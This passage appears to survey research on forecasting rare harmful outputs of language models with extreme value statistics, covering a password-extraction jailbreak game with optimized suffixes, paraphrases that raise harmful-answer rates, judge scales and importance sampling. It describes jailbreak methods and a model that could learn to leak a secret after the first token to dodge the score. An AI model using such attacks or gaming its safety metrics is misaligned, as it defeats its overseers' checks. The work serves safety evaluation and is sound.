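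The evaluation size may matter more than either explanation. Schwarzer and Niekum also varied this size, keeping the deployment set ten times as large as the evaluation set. For offensive opening words, the average error was −2.5 with 1,000 evaluation prompts, +0.4 with 5,000 and +3.4 with 25,000. Forecasts for the same model and the same collection of prompts were thus too low from small sets and too high from large ones. This pattern is consistent with a tail that bends upward at first and flattens near the top, but missing prompt types could also contribute to the errors at small sizes.

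The evidence therefore doesn't show how much of the error on the eleven models came from missing prompt types. It could be anything from none to most of it. Finding out would require sorting the toxic prompts into types and checking whether the riskiest deployment prompts belong to types missing from the evaluation sets.

### A password game with a built-in rare family

In a second experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum made sure that a rare family existed. They put a secret one-token password in Qwen3-0.6B's system prompt and told the model never to reveal it. Each user prompt is an attempt to extract the password, and its elicitation probability is the chance that the first token of the reply is the password. The game lets them study jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) without producing dangerous material.

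Almost all the prompts come from four families of jailbreak templates. For the remaining 0.32%, an algorithm optimized a suffix to make this particular model reveal the password. The families differ greatly in risk. Prompts from the mildest template family never had a leak probability above 0.007, whereas optimized prompts exceeded 0.5 for 25 of the 40 passwords.

Each test set of 935 prompts includes exactly three optimized prompts. A random split puts 44 prompts in the evaluation set and 891 in the deployment set, so the evaluation set contains 0.14 optimized prompts on average and the deployment set contains 2.9. About 87% of the time, all three are in the deployment set, and the forecast is based entirely on the template prompts.

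Schwarzer and Niekum built this mixture to make the forecast fail. They did so because earlier studies had found that harmful prompts cluster into distinct kinds of attack. The game therefore shows how a rare family of prompts affects a forecast when one is present, but it gives no evidence of how often real traffic contains one.

Schwarzer and Niekum drew thousands of random splits for versions of the game at four model sizes. In each split, they checked whether the forecast was too low for the highest-scoring deployment prompt among the optimized prompts that usually succeeded. It was too low 98.3% of the time when none of these optimized prompts had one of the ten highest evaluation scores, and 3.5% of the time when at least one did.

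Before any training, the mean squared error in log10 leak probability was 3.08, which is a typical error of a factor of about 57. A linear correction learned from other passwords gives only limited improvement, because two evaluation sets of template prompts can look alike even when the optimized prompts missing from them differ greatly in risk.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model so that a fixed forecasting method would work better on it, whereas developers usually treat the model as fixed and try to improve the forecast. At each training step, they split a set of prompts at random into an evaluation part and a deployment part, fitted the line to the evaluation part and compared it with the highest deployment scores. They then adjusted the model's parameters to reduce the squared error, giving equal weight to every order of magnitude of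 deployment size beyond the evaluation set.

Schwarzer and Niekum trained on 33 passwords and tested on the other seven. The average squared error fell from 3.08 to 0.070, so the typical error shrank from a factor of 57 to a factor of about 1.8. They report an improvement by a factor of about 60, which is the average of the factors from ten runs, while the ratio of the two average errors is 44. The improvement was less than a factor of 6 when they trained the model simply to leak less, corrected the forecast afterwards, or did both.

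In the other main experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a small grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, so an evaluation set of 96 layouts contained 0.15 of them on average, and a deployment set of 1,920 contained about three. The forecast was for the agent's worst regret, where regret is the amount by which it fell short of the best possible result. Training on the forecasting objective cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, but training the agent only to perform better cut it by a factor of 15. The forecasting objective did better only after a linear correction of the forecasts, with a factor of 52 against 26.

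The first attempt at the password game with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, improved the forecast by a factor of only 1.44. The model leaked the password too often for leaks to be rare, and the training was too short. Schwarzer and Niekum then wrote a stricter system prompt and generated new attacks. The average improvement was then at least 131-fold at all four model sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Results varied widely between runs, and the three runs at 8 billion parameters gave factors of 6, 162 and 224.

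### Safeguards

A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, raising the evaluation scores reduces the error just as lowering the deployment scores does. This happened when Schwarzer and Niekum trained on a fixed split of the prompts without a safeguard. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability on the held-out passwords rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

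Their main safeguard blocks any part of an update that would raise a prompt's score. Scores can still rise, because all prompts share the same parameters and lowering one score can raise another. A separate penalty keeps the model's other behavior close to the original. They draw a new split at every step, because a model trained on a fixed split learns to fit it. With a fixed split, the main safeguard made the model safer but raised the forecast error from 2.9 to 6.4.

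With these safeguards, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Simply training the model to leak less had about the same effect. At such low probabilities, a 50-fold forecast error makes no practical difference, so a developer who only wants to prevent leaks gains little from the better forecast.

Much of the improvement also comes from squeezing the scores closer together, which shrinks every error without straightening the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum estimated how much improvement would remain if the scores kept their original spread. In the version of the game with the stricter system prompt, the main method's improvement factor fell from 185 to 0.20, meaning that the adjusted error was five times larger than before training. They stress that other ways of discounting the squeezing would give different values.

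A gentler version of the training lets scores return to their original values but not exceed them, and limits changes in their spread. It improved the forecast by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts. With the original spread, the factors were 3.5 and 3.2. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of WildChat prompts. These modest gains are probably the fairest measure of how much training can straighten a tail. A perfectly straight tail would have improved the forecasts by factors of only 4.7 and 6.2, because the rank term remains.

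### When the score stops measuring the risk

Training a model against a score can make the score less informative. In the password game, the model could learn to reveal the password in the second token of its reply instead of the first. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and 170 of those leaks came after the first token. The trained model never leaked it. If the replies were independent, this would still be compatible with a leak rate of up to about one in 2,700.

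Schwarzer and Niekum's first training runs on toxic WildChat prompts improved the forecast in all twelve cases, but the trained models stopped working. At 4 billion parameters, the squared error fell from 6.89 to 0.03. The probability of an offensive opening word fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude. However, the models began essentially every reply with a pair of asterisks, and the three tested on ordinary prompts gave no usable reply. The penalty meant to preserve normal behavior had applied only to the token that opens the model's reasoning, not to the first token of the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence that the training works on natural prompts.

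They recommend testing trained models with measurements that were not used in training. In the password game with the stricter system prompt, they tried five other forecasting methods, including a generalized Pareto fit. At the two model sizes they report, each method's error fell by a factor of 153 to 632 after training. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely adapted to one way of fitting the line.

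The training also requires sets of scored prompts as large as the deployment being forecast, so training a model to forecast to a billion prompts means scoring sets of a billion. This training is most useful for a developer who needs many forecasts from small evaluation sets and can score some large sets for training.

### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

So far, the evaluation and deployment prompts have come from the same distribution. If they come from different distributions, the error also includes the difference between the score that one in N evaluation prompts exceeds and the score that one in N deployment prompts exceeds.

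Schwarzer and Niekum tested this in the original password game by drawing evaluation prompts only from the mildest family and deployment prompts from all the others. The squared error before training rose from 3.08 to 13.83, which means forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 5,000. They were too low in 67 of 70 cases. Training under the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of 59, about as much as training without the mismatch. But this training used samples from the deployment families, so it does not protect against a change nobody anticipated.

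Real prompts change over time and differ between user groups and regions. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied 192 such differences. They found that models followed instructions less well when prompts shifted in these ways, especially between user groups and regions, but they did not measure harm.

Williams and colleagues measured misbehavior, but only its average rate. When they predicted the rates of three OpenAI models from WildChat conversations instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. For GPT-5.4, they estimate that the change in conversations since the previous model would by itself have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. Errors of this size are tolerable for common misbehaviors, but we can infer little from them about the worst case, because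 a kind of prompt can be too rare to affect an average and still produce the most extreme score.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount in the tail. They use two standard measures of difference. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

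To construct such a pair, let evaluation scores have an exponential tail with scale 1, so that one prompt in N exceeds log N. Deployment scores follow the same distribution, except that a share of 2/N is shifted up by log N + D. The shifted scores all lie above log N + D, so the score that one prompt in N exceeds is at least D higher in deployment than in evaluation. As N grows, the shifted share shrinks toward zero, and so do the divergence and the distance, whatever the value of D.

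When N is one million and D is 20, both measures are below 0.0001, but the score that one prompt in a million exceeds rises from 13.8 in evaluation to at least 33.8 in deployment. A developer who inspected 10,000 deployment prompts would have a 2% chance of seeing a shifted score.

The result shows that a small overall difference between test and deployment prompts does not prove that their worst cases are similar. But the pair of distributions depends on N, so a sufficiently cautious forecast could still be high enough at a given deployment size.

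An older result removes the dependence on N. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, considered all distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of a Gumbel distribution. However small the permitted divergence, some of these distributions have a tail that falls off no faster than 1/x, so their mean is infinite. A single such distribution differs from the Gumbel distribution by an ever larger amount as the deployment grows.

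Blanchet and Murthy avoid this by using stricter measures, the Rényi divergences of order α above 1, which penalize large probability ratios more heavily. The worst case near a Gumbel distribution then still has a shape parameter of zero. Near a distribution with positive shape ξ, the worst case has shape ξ × α/(α − 1), so a shape of 0.1 becomes 0.2 at α = 2. The worst case gives an upper bound on an extreme level instead of a single estimate. But the analyst has to choose the permitted divergence, and cannot check that choice with data that contain no extreme scores.

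Schwarzer and Niekum give a simpler condition, which is that scores above some level are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in evaluation. A developer can then allow for the difference by forecasting for ρN prompts instead of N. If users raise family B's share from one prompt in 10,000 to one in 100, as in the earlier example, high scores become up to 100 times as common. The return level for a billion outputs then rises to 48.4, the level for 100 billion outputs under the original traffic. If users instead find a phrasing that raises B's scale from 3 to 4, the ratio of the deployment tail to the evaluation tail grows without limit as the score rises, so no value of ρ is large enough.

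## Toxicity scores and the limits of the scoring scale

Schwarzer and Niekum suspected that some of their scores had an upper limit, which a straight-line forecast does not account for. Luca Zhou (2026) encountered such a limit in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, using a toxicity classifier whose scores cannot exceed 1. Zhou fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the scores of whole replies and estimated the shape parameter ξ, which the Gumbel-tail forecasts had fixed at zero.

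Zhou asked whether evaluators can learn anything from the shape that simpler statistics miss. Two models could have the same average toxicity, and the same average among their worst tenth of outputs, while one has a heavier tail and so a far worse one-in-a-billion output. To look for such a pair, Zhou gave four open-weight models 30,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings from the web. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each wrote one completion per prompt, and the severity score was the probability that the completion was toxic, as estimated by a classifier called Detoxify.

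### Five checks

Before the main run, Zhou fixed five checks that a pair of models must pass before anyone compares their shapes.

1. The mean scores are practically equal. The whole 95% interval for their difference must lie within a small tolerance, so a sample too small to reveal a difference does not pass.
2. The means of the worst tenth of scores are practically equal in the same sense.
3. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
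4. The scores above the threshold are compatible with a generalized Pareto distribution according to the Anderson–Darling test, which measures the distance between observed and fitted distributions and gives extra weight to the tails.
5. The estimated shape changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentage points.

A pair that passes counts as different if the 95% intervals for the two shape parameters do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10. No pair met all these conditions. Zhou describes three results that an analyst who had not run the checks might have published.

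### A difference that vanished in a larger sample

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, Zhou added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside Qwen and compared the result with the unaltered model. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, each condition had 100 exceedances. The estimated shape rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with a moderate amount, a difference of 0.28, and the Anderson–Darling test did not reject the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

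The pilot was weak evidence from the start because its 95% intervals, 0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33, overlapped widely. Zhou had also tried four noise levels, and the 0.28 gap is between the lowest and highest of the four estimates. With 100 exceedances per estimate, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.38.

The required sample size follows from a standard result. When ξ is above −1/2, the maximum likelihood estimate of the shape from n exceedances has a variance of about (1 + ξ)²/n. The difference between two models with n exceedances each then has a standard error of (1 + ξ)√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs

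n ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ².

At ξ = 0 this is about 15.7/Δ².

| Difference in shape | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model, if 5% exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

Zhou's 30,000 prompts give 1,500 exceedances, slightly too few to detect a difference of 0.10 in shape. Heavier tails need more data, and at a shape of 0.9, close to the pilot's estimates, the formula requires about 5,700 exceedances, or 113,000 prompts. Zhou treats the formula's result as a minimum because requiring non-overlapping intervals is stricter than the test the formula assumes. In simulations with 1,500 exceedances, this stricter rule detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials, but a difference of 0.10 in only about 46%.

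Block maxima would require many more outputs. The information matrix in *Maximum likelihood estimators based on the block maxima method* (2017) implies that a shape near zero, estimated from k maxima, has a variance of about 0.48/k. Detecting a difference in shape of 0.10 between two models would then require about 750 maxima per model, or 750,000 outputs each in blocks of 1,000. The 200 maxima in the worked example give the shape only to within about ±0.1, too imprecise to extrapolate to a billion outputs.

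### Heavy tails that depend on the scale

In the full run, all four models seemed to have extremely heavy tails, which was the second misleading result. Zhou then transformed each score s to the logit scale, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit, and refitted the distributions.

| Model | Shape on the probability scale, 95th percentile | Shape on the logit scale, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
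| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | −0.055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | −0.099 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.210 | −0.179 |

The shapes in the middle column cannot describe the far tail of a probability. With a shape of 0.9, the return level eventually grows about eightfold each time the event becomes ten times rarer, so two such steps would take a score of 0.02 to 1.3, above the maximum possible score of 1. The Anderson–Darling test rejected three of these four fits but none of the four on the logit scale. The two columns also use different thresholds, so the change of scale may not explain the whole difference.

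The cap at 1 pushes the estimated shape down, although Zhou attributes the heavy-tailed estimates to it. It did so when Zhou raised Mistral-Nemo's threshold to the 99th percentile on the probability scale, and the estimate fell from 1.21 to −1.01. About 14% of the scores above that threshold exceeded 0.9, and Zhou shows that such a pile-up drives the estimate towards −1. An estimate near −1 is also a sign that the fitting has failed. Belzile and Davison (2026) point out in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that the likelihood has no finite maximum. An analyst can make it arbitrarily large by moving the fitted upper limit towards the highest observation.

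The positive shapes have a simpler explanation. A small probability is nearly the exponential of its logit. If the logits have an exponential tail with scale θ, the chance that the probability exceeds x therefore falls like x^(−1/θ), which is a heavy tail with shape θ. Qwen's average score in the pilot was about 0.003, and even its worst tenth averaged only 0.02, so most scores above the 95th percentile were probably still small. A θ of about 1 would produce the shapes Zhou found. The scores then look heavy-tailed until they approach 1, the maximum possible score.

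### The same order, a different shape

A strictly increasing transform T, such as the logit, does not change which completion scores highest. A block maximum exceeds z exactly when its transformed value exceeds T(z), so if z is the true return level on the original scale, T(z) is the true return level on the new one. Fitted return levels do not follow this rule, because a GEV distribution that fits the maxima well on one scale may fit them poorly on another.

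Ocean engineers face this problem with wave heights, because the force on a structure is proportional to the square of the wave height. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for Choice of Measurement Scale in Extreme Value Modeling*, fitted GEV distributions to weekly maxima of North Sea wave height, and then to their squares. The fit to the heights had a shape parameter of −0.12, which implies an upper limit, and a hundred-year level of 14.66 meters. The fit to the squares had a shape parameter of +0.11, which implies no upper limit, and a hundred-year level of 16.27 meters after conversion back to heights. Both 95% intervals for the shape parameter excluded zero.

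Wadsworth and colleagues derive how raising positive scores to a power λ changes the shape at a finite block size:

new shape ≈ ξ + (a/b) × (λ − 1),

where a and b are the constants that rescale the block maxima. If ξ is zero or negative, a/b shrinks to zero as blocks grow, and the power makes no difference in the limit. If ξ is positive, a/b tends to ξ and the limiting shape becomes λξ, so squaring doubles it.

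For the exponential scores in blocks of 1,000, a is 1 and b is 6.9, so squaring the scores raises the shape from 0 to about 0.14, although its limit is still 0. A fit with this shape, extrapolated to a billion outputs, would give a level of 25.6 on the original scale, compared with the true 20.7.

One way to handle this uncertainty is to estimate the power along with the other three parameters. Wadsworth and colleagues tried this in three analyses of simulated normal scores. The ordinary three-parameter intervals missed the true return levels badly in two analyses, while the wider four-parameter intervals covered them in all three. But scores far out in the tail contain little information about the power.

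*Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) argues that, in theory, there is always an increasing transform that makes the extreme value approximation exact. For example, replacing each score with minus the logarithm of the share of outputs above it turns any continuous distribution into an exponential one. But writing down this transform requires already knowing the tail.

Zhou does not claim that the logit is the best choice. The double logarithm that Jones and colleagues used is almost identical to the logit near 1 but compresses small probabilities much more.

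### Return levels near a cap

A return level also becomes less useful as it approaches a cap. Suppose severity s follows the worked example and a classifier reports 1/(1 + e^(7 − s)), which equals one half at s = 7 and never exceeds 1.

| Return level in blocks of 1,000 | Severity s | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 blocks, family A alone | 11.5 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 blocks, family A alone | 13.8 | 0.9989 |
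| 1,000,000 blocks, family A alone | 20.7 | 0.999999 |
| 1,000,000 blocks, both families | 34.5 | 0.999999999999 |

The hidden family makes the worst outputs far more severe but barely changes the classifier's score. The logit of the score equals s − 7 here, so it would recover the difference if the score were stored exactly, but the computer may already have rounded the score to 1. Standard 32-bit numbers have no value between about 0.99999994 and 1, so the largest finite logit is about 16.6, which corresponds to a severity of 23.6.

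A real classifier has a deeper problem, because it estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how much harm the text would do. Zhou prints three completions by Mistral-Nemo that scored above 0.995. One contains a fictional murder threat, one is a complaint about a football club and one includes a quoted argument among passengers. The threat scored 0.9956 and the complaint 0.9951, or 5.4 and 5.3 on the logit scale. Taking logits spreads out the scores near 1 but adds no information about severity.

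### Scores in grades

Many evaluations use a judge model that assigns one of a few grades, such as 1 to 5. If some outputs receive the top grade, nearly every block maximum equals that grade when the blocks are large enough. Feidt (2013), in *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes*, states the general result that no rescaling gives such maxima a non-degenerate limit.

If one output in 1,000 gets grade 5, about 63% of blocks of 1,000 contain a 5, and almost all blocks of 10,000 do. The return level is then 5 for every return period of two blocks or more, no matter how severe the worst outputs in the top grade are. An evaluator can still estimate how often the model reaches the top grade, but estimating that proportion doesn't require a GEV distribution. StrongREJECT, the judge in a later study of repeated sampling, also has a top score.

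Removing the top grade does not guarantee that the maximum score has a non-degenerate limit. Suppose the score is a count with no upper limit, such as the number of dangerous steps in a reply. According to the theorem that Feidt cites, a non-degenerate limit requires that, among outputs scoring at least k, the share scoring exactly k shrinks to zero as k grows. If half of the outputs that reach any count stop there, this share stays at one half, so the condition fails. The maximum of n outputs then falls below k with probability close to exp(−n/2^k).

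| Outputs | Maximum below 10 | Maximum below 11 | Maximum below 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 37% | 61% | 78% |
| 1,448 | 24% | 49% | 70% |
| 2,048 | 14% | 37% | 61% |

At 2,048 outputs, the percentages are the same as in the first row, but each applies to a count one higher. They keep cycling as the sample grows and never settle on one distribution. Relabeling the counts cannot fix this. *An elementary approach to extreme values theory* (2008) proves that scores of this type, called geometric, have no non-degenerate limit, even with a different nondecreasing transform for each sample size.

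Some discrete scores satisfy the condition. Feidt gives the example of a heavy-tailed score rounded up to whole numbers, which satisfies it because the steps between neighboring values become negligible compared with the spread of the tail. For geometric scores, Feidt instead approximates the maximum by a Gumbel distribution confined to whole numbers. In the example above, with blocks of 1,000, this approximation's error in any probability is at most 0.015. So the missing limit matters less in practice than it might seem, as long as the analyst accounts for the rounding.

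*How Long Should a Block Be?* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) describes how to account for rounding when fitting a GEV distribution. The method replaces the density at the reported score in the usual likelihood with the probability that the unrounded score lay in the interval that rounds to it. This would suit a judge that scores from 0 to 100 and rarely gives 100. It doesn't help when a scale's top grade means "this bad or worse", because the data contain no information about how much worse.

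### A difference at one threshold

Zhou's third misleading result concerns the choice of threshold. If scores above one threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution, scores above any higher threshold do too, with the same shape parameter. Analysts therefore plot the estimated shape parameter against the threshold and look for a flat stretch. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) calls this method subjective, because estimates at neighboring thresholds are dependent and become more uncertain as the threshold rises.

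On the logit scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. Only one of the 30 comparisons, Qwen against Llama-3.1-8B at the 97th percentile, passed the first four checks and showed a clear difference. Their shape estimates differed by 0.139, and the intervals did not overlap. Zhou dismissed this as a result of testing many thresholds, because Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 at the neighboring ones.

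This gap is harder to dismiss than the two earlier examples. Zhou writes that Qwen's estimate changed this much in both directions, but the published values are 0.008 at the 97th percentile and −0.004 at the 99th. The gap between the two models at the 99th percentile was 0.095, not much smaller than before. Qwen's estimate must therefore change mainly between the 95th and 97th percentiles, which could mean that the 95th was too low a threshold. With about 900 exceedances per model, a gap of 0.139 is roughly three standard errors. That is borderline evidence after 30 comparisons, but it does not rule out a real difference.

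The stability check is also strict for samples of this size. Even if both models' scores followed generalized Pareto distributions exactly, at least one estimate would change by more than 0.05 between the 97th and 99th percentiles about half the time. Zhou acknowledges that the 0.05 tolerance has no theoretical basis.

Zhou based the final conclusion on the 99th percentile, the only threshold at which all four fits passed the Anderson–Darling test. Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were the only pair with practically equal means and tail means, and the intervals for their shape parameters overlapped. But 30,000 prompts leave only 300 scores above the 99th percentile, fewer than the minimum of 500 in Zhou's third check. By the sample-size formula, 300 scores are enough to reliably detect only shape differences of about 0.23 or more. Zhou therefore describes the result as a failure to detect a difference,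 not as evidence that none exists.

Estimated return levels can be more stable than the estimated shape parameter, because errors in the shape and scale partly cancel. In 139 summers of rainfall data from Padua, Belzile and Davison found that the estimated shape varied considerably with the threshold, while the hundred-year level stayed nearly constant. But a hundred years is shorter than that record, whereas a forecast from 30,000 outputs to a billion extrapolates more than four orders of magnitude beyond the data.

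### What a mixture does to the shape

An unstable shape can also be a sign of mixed prompt families. Belzile and Davison give a formula for the shape that best describes the scores just above a threshold s. This local shape is the rate at which r(s) rises with s, where r(s) is the probability of exceeding s divided by the probability density at s.

For a single exponential family, r(s) is constant and the local shape is zero. When families A and B are mixed, r(s) rises from about 1 to 3 as B becomes dominant. The local shape is 0.03 at a score of 10 and 0.25 at 13.8, where the families contribute equally. It peaks at 0.33 near 15.5 and falls back to 0.06 at 20. A stability plot covering this range would show that no single shape fits.

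A moderately sized test does not reach that far. In the test of 200,000 outputs, the threshold that leaves 100 exceedances is about 7.6, where the local shape is only 0.007, so the plot would look flat.

Results from Zhou's second scorer hint at a mixture in real data. Zhou rescored the same completions by how unpredictable their tokens were, on average, to a judge model, Qwen2.5-3B. This score has no upper limit, so a cap cannot distort the fit. The Anderson–Darling test still rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for all four models, and for Qwen with added noise, at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles.

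Among the highest-scoring completions, Zhou found a fragment of JavaScript in the middle of a football newsletter, a leftover end-of-text marker and some unnatural instructions about fonts. Zhou suggests that the tail mixes structurally different kinds of text, and a mixture of prompt types could cause such a misfit. But Zhou did not sort the completions by type, fit the types separately or formally compare their shapes, so the explanation remains untested. Differences in length might also contribute, because averages over fewer tokens vary more. These examples are also harmless, so we would learn little about dangerous outputs even from a perfect fit to this score.

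### A GEV distribution for response lengths

One study of language models does fit a GEV distribution, but to the length of responses, not their harm. In *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer questions from a public collection and counted the words in each answer. They fitted the distribution to the lengths of all the answers, 6,945 at one sampling temperature and 7,356 at another, without forming blocks or taking maxima. The extremal types theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a GEV distribution. Here it is only a flexible curve that happens to match most of the lengths, and the researchers found that it fitted the longest ones poorly.

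They also misread the sign of the shape parameter. They estimated it at −0.41 and concluded that response lengths have an upper limit. But they used the Python library SciPy, which defines the shape with the opposite sign. In the notation used here, ξ is +0.41, which means a heavy tail with no upper limit. SciPy's reference page, *Generalized Extreme Value Distribution*, includes a warning that other sources use the opposite convention.

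Other figures in the same study confirm the sign error. Jiao and colleagues report "maximum lengths" of 58.6 and 60.8 words for ordinary prompts, which match the ceilings that follow from the wrong sign, but the longest answers had 741 and 680 words. When the researchers fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the longest 5% of answers at the higher temperature, its shape was +0.36. Raising the threshold to the 97th percentile halved the shape to +0.18, so the estimate's sensitivity to the threshold is also a problem.

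## Harmful requests sampled ten thousand times each

Angell and colleagues measured how often models give harmful answers to 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public collection that comes with its own judge model. They sent the requests without jailbreaks to five open-weight models trained to refuse them, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model. The judge scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 0.75. From these counts they estimated elicitation probabilities, not return levels, and they did not fit an extreme value distribution.

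### How much requests differ

The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer. To produce the greedy answer, the model always picks the most likely next token. The middle column comes from a smaller test of three models on 100 of the requests.

| Model | One greedy answer | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | not reported | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 11% | 74.0% |
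| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 17% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 5% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | not reported | 17.9% |

If all requests had the same elicitation probability, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer would rise much faster between 100 and 10,000 samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, a share of 11% after 100 samples would mean a probability of about 0.0012 per answer, and nearly every request would get a harmful answer within 10,000 samples. But 26% of the requests got none, so their elicitation probabilities are probably below 0.0003. For Phi-4, a common probability would give a share of 99% after 10,000 samples, but the observed share was 27%.

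Which model looks safer depends on how often people retry. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request. The share of requests that get at least one harmful answer is a crude measure, because after 10,000 samples it hardly distinguishes an elicitation probability of 0.0005 from one of 0.5.

With so many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge makes fewer mistakes than that. If all the answers it flagged for that model were mistakes, spread evenly over the requests, the error rate would be about two in 100,000. The same rate would account for only 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. But the judge may make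 more mistakes on Llama's answers, for example if more of them comply in part.

### Paraphrases of one request

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. (It refused to paraphrase the other four, which concerned biological risks.) They then estimated each paraphrase's elicitation probability with a method described below.

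One request asks for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million for the original wording and 0.28 for the riskiest paraphrase, which did little more than swap in a few synonyms. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate rose from 0.0002 to 0.45. If users sent each of the 25 paraphrases equally often, the riskiest one alone would bring Llama's average to at least 0.011, about 86,000 times the estimate for the original.

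These examples overstate the effect of a typical paraphrase because they compare one original with the highest of 25 estimates. Some paraphrases also soften the request. In one printed example, the paraphrase omits the user's admission that they want to trick a store into a refund. Still, direct sampling confirms that the riskiest paraphrases are much riskier than the originals. Within 100 samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their riskiest paraphrases. The figures were 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 5% and 31% for Phi-4.

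The wordings of one request therefore do not form a single prompt family. If an evaluator sorts prompts by topic, or even by request, a few wordings can still produce nearly all the harmful answers in a group.

### Importance sampling

Counting harmful answers is an inefficient way to measure small probabilities. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, 10,000 samples will include no harmful answers 37% of the time. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples leave a 95% interval for the probability from 0.00048 to 0.0018.

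Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing answers from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the rare event is more common. Each answer then gets a weight that corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues use as their proposal an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily but otherwise stays close to the original. Let f(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, let g(x) be the same probability for the proposal, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls x harmful and 0 otherwise. With k answers drawn from the proposal, the estimate is

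(1/k) × [ h(x_1) f(x_1)/g(x_1) + … + h(x_k) f(x_k)/g(x_k) ].

Answer x appears with probability g(x) and contributes h(x) f(x)/g(x), so its average contribution is h(x) f(x). Summing over all possible answers gives the original model's elicitation probability, so the estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original model can.

For example, suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the proposal makes every harmful answer 2,000 times as likely. About 100 of 500 samples from the proposal are then harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000, and the estimate has a relative standard error of about 9%. A sample of 500 answers from the original would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Real weights vary from answer to answer, which makes the estimate less precise.

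Angell and colleagues found that estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary ones, and they estimated that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, which they tested on 20 harmless but leading questions each, and it helped most where the behavior was rarest.

However, the comparison leaves out requests with no harmful answer among the 10,000 ordinary samples. These make up 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, and direct counting is least useful for them. Some of the published estimates, such as one of 5 × 10^(−12) for Phi-4, are far too small to check by counting.

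A very low estimate can also mean that the proposal rarely samples some kinds of harmful answer. Suppose the original model gives one kind with probability 10^(−6) and another with probability 9 × 10^(−6), a total of 10^(−5). The proposal gives the first kind half the time but the second only once in 100,000 tries. In 99% of tests with 1,000 samples, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about 10^(−6), ten times too low. In the other 1%, a single answer with an enormous weight makes the estimate about 90 times too high. The estimate is correct on average, even though almost every test underestimates the risk.

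The tester would see nothing wrong in the usual result, because all the observed weights look alike. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that stable weights do not guarantee that a proposal covers every way the event can happen. This is similar to the problem of a hidden prompt family, but it occurs among the answers to a single prompt.

### A forecast for unseen requests

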